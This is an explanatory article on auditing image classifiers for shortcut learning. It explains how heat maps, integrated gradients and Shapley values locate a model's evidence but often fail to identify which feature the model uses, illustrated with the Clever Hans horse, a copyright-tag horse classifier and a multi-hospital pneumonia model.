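# Where a Classifier Looks and Which Feature It Uses: Why Auditors Need Both

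## Where a classifier looks and what it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's scores for labelled examples agree with the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on pictures they kept out of training.

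This procedure doesn't specify which property of the pictures the network should use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: judge the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or check the position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the layout, because it had learned to use position.

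Position was a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with what the label stands for. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces shortcuts to two sources. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so a bird classifier can label many photos correctly from the background alone. Other correlations come from the way someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the proper evidence.

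Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and contain the same correlations. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe how accuracy usually stays high throughout development but can fall sharply when the model is used on data in which the shortcut has changed or disappeared. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut for its correct answers a *Clever Hans classifier*, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

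So an auditor has to find out what the classifier's correct answers depend on. A common tool for this is the *heat map* (also called an attribution map or saliency map), an overlay that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to the model's output.

### Making a heat map

The easiest kind to understand needs nothing but a grey square. Take a chest X-ray to which a classifier gives a pneumonia score of 0.90, and divide it into nine equal blocks. Cover the top left block with grey, run the classifier again, and subtract the new score from 0.90. Uncover that block, cover the next one, and repeat. Nine runs produce nine drops (the numbers here are invented):

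| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| **Middle** | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Bottom** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A heat map colours each block by its drop in score and overlays the colours on the X-ray. The top right corner is brightest because covering it lowers the score by 0.55, while covering either of the blocks over the lungs, at the left and right of the middle row, lowers it by at most 0.06.

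In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of photographs with a square to test a network that sorted images into 1,000 classes. They wanted to know where in the image the network got its evidence, from the object itself or from its surroundings. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

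This method, called occlusion, is slow because the classifier has to run again for every block. The results also depend on block size. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a December 2022 interactive article by Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain, describes a cat-and-dog classifier whose training data had a watermark on every cat picture. Large blocks exposed the watermark, but smaller ones didn't because each left most of it visible.

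Gradient maps avoid the reruns by covering all pixels in a single computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a tiny change in each pixel's value would change the class score, and shaded each pixel by the size of that effect. They called the result the "spatial support" of the class.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work further inside the network, at its last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of *channels*, each of which responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image. For a class $c$, Grad-CAM weights the activity map $A^k$ of each channel $k$ by $\alpha_k^c$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

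$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used.

### One corner, four features

Each of these maps gives a *location*, the set of pixels that hold the model's evidence. A *feature* is a property one can compute from the pixels, such as brightness, texture, shape or the presence of a word. One location can contain several features.

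Suppose the hot corner of the X-ray contains a small white label that reads WARD 3. A classifier could use the corner's brightness, the ward named on the label, the typeface of one hospital's machine, or the presence of a label where other films are plain black. If four classifiers each used a different one of these properties, the grey square would produce the same hot corner for all of them, because it removes all four properties at once.

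The models would fail under different conditions, though. The brightness model would fail on a film with glare in the corner, and the lettering model would fail after the hospital renumbered its wards. The font model would fail when the hospital bought a new machine, and the presence model would fail as soon as a second hospital began to label its films.

*Feature identity* is the question of which property at a location the output depends on. A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. An auditor can test whether the model relies on the label's brightness by dimming it while keeping the text legible, or on its text by rewriting it as WARD 5 in the same type and at the same brightness.

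Researchers have disagreed for years about which features real networks use. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues described a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks labelled it an elephant, and the team argued that such networks depend strongly on texture and largely neglect overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour cues in a controlled way instead of setting them against each other in one picture. They found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, though models for medical images rely more on colour and models for remote sensing rely more on texture. Because the cat's texture and shape occupy the same part of the picture, a heat map centred on the animal is consistent with either view.

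In one demonstration of Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. It scored only 82% on a further test. Grad-CAM highlighted the face and hairstyle, but a face has many features, and the map did not show which of them the network used. Two other facts supported the team's diagnosis of a gender stereotype. The network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the search results 78% of the doctor pictures showed men while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test.

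### The horse that could not count

In 1904 German newspapers argued for months about Hans, a horse that answered questions on arithmetic, spelling, the calendar and music, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Mr. von Osten of Berlin, had spent four years teaching him. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then set up a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), a translation of his 1907 German book, reports them in enough detail to separate the steps that found *where* the horse's evidence lay from those that found *what* it was.

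Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer without help. The experimenters held up number cards so that nobody present could see them, and alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the number, so that the horse's mood couldn't explain a bad run. Hans got 98% right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when he didn't. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew both numbers.

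The answers were therefore coming from a person. Pfungst next found that Hans did equally well when the questioner never asked the question, even silently, so the cue had to come during the tapping.

The next tests used blinders, a literal form of occlusion. With a large pair, 15 centimetres square, Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner (6%), and in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could. An earlier, smaller pair had nearly spoiled the experiment because Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which would mean that Hans did not need to see anyone to answer correctly.

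The findings so far show only where the evidence lay, which was in the visible body of an informed questioner during the tapping. Stumpf conceded in his introduction that without Pfungst the team might have shown only that Hans depended on "visual stimuli in general". The questioner's face, gaze, posture or hands might have carried the signal.

Pfungst found his candidate for the feature by watching. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Because the man might have moved in response to the horse stopping, two observers with stopwatches timed the man and the horse separately. The head moved first in most of the tests, although the readings for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were much messier than those for the other questioners.

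Pfungst settled the question by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head a little without straightening or bending his body, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

He then varied the movement itself. Moving the head from side to side, or forward and back, did not stop the horse. Raising an arm or the nearer elbow did, and so did lifting a placard meant to hide the questioner's face. The feature Hans responded to was therefore upward movement, even when it occurred somewhere other than the head.

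Retellings of the Clever Hans story can name the right part of the body but the wrong feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, for example, describes Hans as relying on subtle facial expressions and failing when he could not see the human face. But Pfungst had found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still make him stop tapping with a movement of the head. Raised eyebrows and flared nostrils seemed to work too, but Pfungst could not rule out that a slight head movement accompanied them.

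### Four outcomes of an audit

An auditor has some idea of where a model should find its evidence and which feature it should use. A model can fail either expectation while meeting the other.

| Place | Feature | Impression from the heat map alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Right | Sound, and it is |
| Expected | Wrong | Sound, but it isn't |
| Unexpected | Wrong | Suspect, and it is |
| Unexpected | Right | Suspect, but it isn't |

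The Google PAIR article has examples of three of these. Its "Normal Model", trained on pictures without watermarks, recognises cats properly, and its maps highlight eyes, noses and body shape. It looks in the expected place and uses the right feature. The "Watermark Model" looks in an unexpected place, the corner, and uses the wrong feature. It labelled almost every picture a dog when tested on a different collection without the watermarks that had helped it. The best-known published cases are of this second kind, including a horse classifier that used a copyright tag (mentioned by Delzer and Bender) and a pneumonia model that could use a hospital's metal token (described by Geirhos and colleagues).

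A third model in the article relies on the animal's colour. Its maps highlight the face and body, much as the Normal Model's do, and the authors warn that in such a case the maps "might even do more harm than good". The authors could tell the two models apart because they knew what each one relied on, but an auditor examining somebody else's model starts without that knowledge.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows how using a wrong feature in roughly the right place can harm a detector's performance. The paper studies a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each new photograph with photographs of flawless products. The detector's heat maps lay largely on the actual defects, with some spill onto the background. A second analysis, which divided the score by fineness of detail as well as by pixel, traced that spill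 mostly to very fine detail. The team then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths such detail away. Although the pictures had improved, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Because of the spill, this is not a pure case of the second outcome, but a faint glow on the background would hardly lead anyone to suspect the resizing software.

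The remaining outcome, a right feature in an unexpected place, is harder to illustrate. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give a partial example with the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. Heat maps for birds almost always point to the head or upper body. Using their method, which splits the map by channel, they found a channel for red spots that contributed at both the head and a red stripe in the tail feathers. Someone who expected the evidence at the head might distrust the tail, but the red there is also plumage. The example is imperfect because the tail is still part of the bird, and the channel might respond just as well to a red berry.

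We can therefore ask whether a method of auditing a classifier recovers a position, a feature or both, and whether its result would have been different if the model had used another feature in the same place. The answer to the second question is yes for Pfungst's sideways head movements but no for his blinders, which would have ruined the horse's score whether it was reading a face, a hand or a nod.

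## Why the same location is compatible with different features

A grey square couldn't distinguish between the four classifiers that used the ward label in different ways, but a subtler kind of heat map might. A tag only two pixels wide is enough to test this by hand.

### A tag two pixels wide

Suppose the tag covers two pixels, $p$ and $q$. Both have the value 1 in every picture with the tag and 0 in every picture without it. Model A adds the two values, $p+q$. Model B multiplies them and doubles the result, $2pq$. Both models output 2 for every tagged picture and 0 for every other one, but they use different features. A measures the pixels' total brightness, while B responds only when both are lit.

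*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compares a picture $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images this is usually solid black. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the picture and accumulates the score's sensitivity to each pixel along the way:

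$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The line from a black baseline to the tagged picture runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. In model A the slope with respect to $p$ is 1 everywhere, so $p$ receives $\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1$. In model B the slope is $2q$, which equals $2\alpha$ on this line, so $p$ receives $\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$. The same calculation gives $q$ a value of 1 in both models.

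*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe several ways to apply them to a model. In the simplest, every feature starts at its baseline value, and one switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score that it causes, averaged over all possible orders:

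$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ switched on. Two pixels allow just two orders:

| | Change if $p$ goes first | Change if $p$ goes second | Shapley value of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| **Model B** | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 |

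The calculation includes an input on which the models differ. When only $p$ is on, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, but averaging then removes this difference.

The match follows from two properties that both methods share. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, here 2. *Symmetry* means that two pixels with equal values and interchangeable roles in the model get equal shares. Any method with these properties must assign 1 to each pixel for every model that treats the pixels alike and scores 2 with the tag and 0 without it. Products of many features have a similar problem. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets exactly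 $1/d$ of the score, even if one value is far larger than the rest.

Occluding the whole tag doesn't distinguish the models, since it lowers both scores from 2 to 0. Occluding one pixel at a time lowers the score by 1 in model A and by 2 in model B, but a heat map that scales its colours to the largest drop would look the same for both.

In the input $(2,0)$, one pixel is twice as bright as in the tag and the other is dark. Model A outputs 2, as it would for the whole tag, and model B outputs 0. The attributions also differ here, since integrated gradients gives $(2,0)$ for A and $(0,0)$ for B.

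The example proves only that two models can agree on every picture in the data, have identical maps for a tagged picture and respond identically when someone covers the tag, and still compute different things from the tag. A richer set of test inputs separates the models, and a richer kind of attribution can too. *Integrated Hessians*, the method in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), applies integrated gradients to its own output to score pairs of pixels. On the tagged picture, the score for $p$ paired with $q$ is 0 in model A and ½ in model B.

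### One map for a husky and a flute

A map can be nearly the same for two labels, just as it was the same for two models in the tag example. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows this with a picture of a dog, mapping the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". If the map explained why the picture shows a husky, it would explain equally well why it shows a flute. Rudin concludes that knowing where a network looks doesn't tell us what it does with that part of the image, and criticises the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label, which hides such similarities.

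We can't tell from a single picture how often this happens, and it has two possible explanations. The network may use different features of the same dog for the two labels, in which case the maps show the right location but not which feature each label depends on. Or the maps may have little to do with either score, and then even the location is in doubt. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, and *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that heat fell on watermarks almost regardless of what the networks had learned.

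### The impossibility theorem

Completeness ties a pixel's attribution to the whole change from the baseline to the picture, while an auditor usually wants to know how the model behaves near the actual picture. Take a model with one pixel, a baseline of 0 and a picture in which the pixel equals 1. Compare $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$ with $g(x)=\max(0,2x-1)$. Both rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in each. But slightly dimming the pixel has no effect on $f$, which is flat there, while $g$ falls at twice the rate of the dimming. Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x=1$ the Shapley value is +2, although raising $x$ any further lowers the score.

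Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this weakness into a general result. Suppose an auditor wants to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near a picture, for example whether or not the score responds to a certain pixel. The auditor sees the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them. Call the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a response its sensitivity, and its worst-case chance of correctly reporting no response its specificity. Then

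$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin that ignores the attributions altogether already achieves a total of 1.

The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and *linear*. A linear method's attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the picture doesn't determine its behaviour between the picture and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

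An auditor looking for shortcuts therefore can't safely use a rule like "the model relies on the X-ray's watermark if the heat there exceeds some threshold". In the worst case that rule is no better than guessing, and its results were also close to random in the team's tests on image data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* instead proposes deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly, in this case by changing the watermark's pixels many times and recording the scores.

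The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of models, and a particular trained network may be much better behaved. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation narrows down a model's possible behaviour on other inputs, beyond what its prediction already reveals. They find that a gradient explanation doesn't do this if the model could be any differentiable function, but does if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. They prove this for tabular data and leave images to future work, but the two-pixel tag illustrates the principle. Somebody who knows that the model is a weighted sum of pixels can read both weights off the attributions $(1,1)$ and correctly predict a score of 2 for the input $(2,0)$, while somebody without that knowledge couldn't rule out a score of 0.

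*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. In the tag example, a group attribution could give the pair of pixels a joint score of 2 in model B and give each pixel its own score of 1 in model A.

### A pixel that carries no information about the label

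So far the model has used evidence associated with the label, but a model can also have good reason to depend on a pixel that is statistically unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to such *suppressor variables* in 2014. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what many attribution methods do with them.

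Let $z$ be +1 for diseased skin and −1 for healthy skin. One pixel lies on the suspicious spot, but glare from a lamp, $\eta$, contaminates it. A second pixel lies on normal skin nearby and picks up only the glare:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

On its own, the second pixel contains no information about the disease. But subtracting it from the first gives $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which gives the correct diagnosis every time. With a glare of 3, for instance, the pixel values are $(4,3)$ for a diseased patient and $(2,3)$ for a healthy one, so the differences are +1 and −1. The ideal weights are 1 and −1, and a map of their absolute values is equally bright at both pixels. If the second pixel recorded the glare at only a third of its strength, its weight would have to be −3, and it would be three times as bright on the map as the pixel on the lesion.

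Wilming and colleagues found that plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and pixel flipping all give weight to the suppressor. Pixel flipping is a common check on heat maps that removes pixels and measures the loss in performance. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also found that many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present. Some methods give the suppressor exactly zero because they take the statistics of the training data into account. One of these measures the covariance between each pixel and the model's output.

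Whether the weight on the second pixel is a mistake depends on whether it is meant to show what the model relies on or which pixels are associated with the disease. The score falls by 1 when the second pixel rises by 1 and the first is held fixed, so the model does rely on the second pixel. Giving that pixel zero weight correctly shows that it isn't associated with the disease, but hides the model's dependence on it. A nonzero weight correctly shows the dependence, and the error comes when somebody infers from it that normal skin predicts disease.

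That error can lead to the wrong repair. A watermark that appears mostly on one class is a shortcut, and a developer should stop the model from using it. If the watermark appears equally often on every class and partly covers the object, it may be a suppressor, since the model can use it to work out what lies underneath. A heatmap can highlight the watermark in either case. Edited images don't necessarily distinguish the two because, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) observes, the changes that flip a good model's output may include changes to suppressors, which have no effect on the condition being predicted.

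### Features that always occur together

In the X-ray example, if every ward label reads WARD 3 in the same typeface and no other film has any lettering, a model that depends on the words and a model that depends on the typeface will give identical scores on every film in the archive. No statistic computed from those scores, including accuracy, can distinguish the two models. More films from the same hospital won't help, so an auditor needs a film with WARD 3 in another typeface, or other words in the same one.

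Heat-map methods create new inputs, such as films with grey squares or darkened copies, but covering or darkening the label changes the words and the typeface together. The attributions may also depend on how the auditor lists the features. Kumar and colleagues examine a version of Shapley values that fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. If a payoff of 1 requires both feature A and feature B, each gets ½. Adding a feature C that always equals B raises A's share to ⅔ and gives B and C ⅙ each, although the model's behaviour on real data hasn't changed. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless one, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers for B, depending on whether they listed C.

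Filling in the gaps this way can also credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes $y^2$, yet a second variable, $x$, gets half the credit because its values match those of $y$ at the input in question. The alternative is to mix values even when they don't fit together. This never credits an ignored feature, but it requires scoring inputs that don't occur in the data, where the network may behave erratically. Slack and others, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that SHAP uses.

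Ranking the features doesn't solve the problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that two such features are equally likely to come out in either order. They recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which makes the ranking more stable, but an auditor usually has to judge a single model.

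If the words and the typeface always appeared together, it would never matter to a patient which one the network used. The most useful test films therefore imitate changes that could plausibly happen, such as the same words in another typeface. A label with its letters scattered at random would also separate the two features, but the network's response to it might be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary films.

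### Features without a location

Some features have no specific location. For example, a model might score a picture by its average brightness, $F(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. The gradient is $1/n$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $x_i/n$ at pixel $i$, so its map is a dimmer copy of the picture. On a chest X-ray, the pale bones would be brightest, and an auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was examining the ribs.

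Contrast and stain colour raise the same difficulty, as does the very fine detail that the defect detector in the previous section relied on. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for a related kind of feature in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns that each stretch across the whole frame, and the widths and directions of the stripes are the picture's *frequencies*. The team kept a random subset of frequencies, discarded the rest, and measured how well a network still recognised each class. They then searched the best subsets more finely.

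For some classes, both convolutional networks and transformers achieved a high recognition rate with only about 5% of the frequencies. Unlike a heat map, which shows only position, this result identifies a feature without locating it. It doesn't establish that the feature is harmful. Most of these frequency patterns corresponded to textures, and networks that used them did well on new photographs that preserved texture but worse on sketches, cartoons and other renditions.

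### Rejecting a model and clearing it

A heat map can still give an auditor enough reason to reject a model. If a horse classifier depends on a copyright tag, the auditor doesn't need to find out whether it uses the letters, their colour or their edges, because none of them has anything to do with horses. The location is enough here only because every feature in it is unacceptable. Heat on the horse isn't enough to clear the classifier, which may only have learned that the horses in its training data were brown. The auditor would have to know which feature it uses and that the feature is a good one.

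The logic is sound, but it assumes that the model depends on the tag, and a bright patch on a map doesn't guarantee that. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. Agreement among several methods doesn't fully settle the question either, because they may all give the same wrong explanation, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. Bilodeau's theorem also implies that, for complete and linear methods, a bright tag can be as misleading as a dark one.

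Occlusion is more reliable here. Covering the pixels one at a time in model B gives drops of 2 and 2, which add up to 4, so occlusion isn't complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Each drop directly measures the model's response, but the grey square may itself disturb the network. Replacing the tag with ordinary grass is a better test. If the horse score then falls sharply, the auditor can reject the model without knowing which feature of the tag it used.

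The other premise, that nothing useful lies outside the object, does not hold for every task. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients highlights part of the leaf as well as the insect. They suggest that context may legitimately contribute to the prediction here. As with the waterbirds, whether it does depends on the task. A leaf may be reasonable evidence for identifying butterflies in a field guide, but relying on leaves may cause errors on pinned museum specimens.

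Suppressors are a harder exception, because the outside pixel carries no information about the label and the model is still right to use it. An auditor who rejected the skin classifier for depending on normal skin would be discarding a perfect correction for glare. But if a new lamp put unrelated amounts of glare on the two pixels, subtracting one from the other would add noise instead of removing it, and the model would do worse than one that used the lesion alone. The auditor would have good reason to worry about the second pixel, but would need to test the model under a different lamp to find out whether the correction still works.

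A dark area on a saliency map is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores that part of the image. Rudin grants that saliency maps can help show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out, but even this use has exceptions. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two pixel values, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives the first pixel all the credit and the second none. Yet setting the second pixel to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Shapley values would split the credit equally in this case, but *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that they can also give exactly zero to a feature that is relevant to a prediction.

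Günther and colleagues suggest that weak guarantees may matter less when people use explanations for exploration or debugging. If the map highlights a tag and this turns out to be a false alarm, the auditor has only edited a few pictures unnecessarily. It is riskier to skip the test because a tag is dark, so a tag that could plausibly act as a shortcut is worth erasing even if the map shows no heat there.

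## Cases where the heat map pointed outside the object

### A copyright tag on one horse in five

The horse classifier with the copyright tag was a real model, trained on pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that describes small greyscale patches of a photograph, summarises the descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared it with a deep neural network. The network had an average precision of 74% on sheep, against 50% for the Fisher vector classifier, but the two were almost level on horses, at 82% and 80%.

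The team made its heat maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the model. At each layer, every unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. On a picture of a horse, the network's heat map highlighted the animal. The Fisher model's map highlighted almost only the bottom left corner, where a careful look revealed a small copyright tag. The average map over many horse pictures was hot in the same corner.

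*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by largely the same team, reported such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the team edited the tag out of one picture, the Fisher model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the Fisher model labelled it a horse.

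The car picture is the stronger test. Erasing a tag might lower a score simply by disturbing the picture, but disturbance alone seems unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse.

Pasting the whole tag transfers its wording, typeface and dense fine edges at once. We can rule out colour, because the model works on greyscale patches. Position may be part of the feature, since the model keeps a separate summary for each part of the picture, and the team suspects that this encouraged it to specialise. The same tag at the top right might have had no effect. To find out which other pictures would fool the model, an auditor could start by pasting a different caption into the same corner.

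### Sorting heat maps by computer

Someone had to look at individual heat maps to find the tag, which isn't practical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which groups a model's heat maps so that a person has to inspect only the groups.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every picture in a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal table that holds each map's number of links. In the simplest version, the analysis computes the eigenvalues of

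$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher model's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups. In one group the heat was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on the hurdles of a show-jumping course. In the other two it was on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The team already knew about the tag, so this checked that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut.

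SpRAy split one feature, the tag, into two groups. It compares maps by where their heat lies, and the tag's heat presumably forms a different pattern when an upright map and a wide map shrink to the same square. Because it compares location, SpRAy could also put two features into a single group if they occupied the same spot.

An auditor can use a heat map to tell two correlated features apart when they lie in different places. For example, both models recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, so accuracy alone would suggest that both used the hurdles. The Fisher model's heat did lie on the hurdles, but the network's lay on the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles also tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this view apparently helped the network.

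SpRAy also found a shortcut that nobody had suspected, this time in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For photographs of aeroplanes, this often added strips of plain blue. One group of aeroplane heat maps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The team had previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this pattern.

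To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed how they made the pictures square. They filled the borders with random noise, a random plain colour, sky blue, or a mirror image of the photograph's edge, or they cropped the picture instead. Noise lowered the aeroplane score most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue. On pictures without an aeroplane, filling the borders with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

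These tests identify a feature as well as a location. The noise, the random colour and the sky blue all filled the same strips, so the differences between their scores must come from the contents. The network responded to smooth areas, particularly sky-coloured ones, along the top and bottom of the frame. It relied on them only partly, since it mostly recognised aeroplanes from the aeroplanes themselves.

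### The metal token and the three hospital systems

In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia model trained in one place would be accurate in another. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

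They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random film with the disease higher than a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The NIH model had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. The Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.802 on Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on NIH films. Both models did slightly worse on Indiana films than on films from their own institution, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

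A model trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH did much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on new films pooled from the two. But its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, using only where each film came from, has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled films.

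A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify where each film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Another network distinguished films from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 films.

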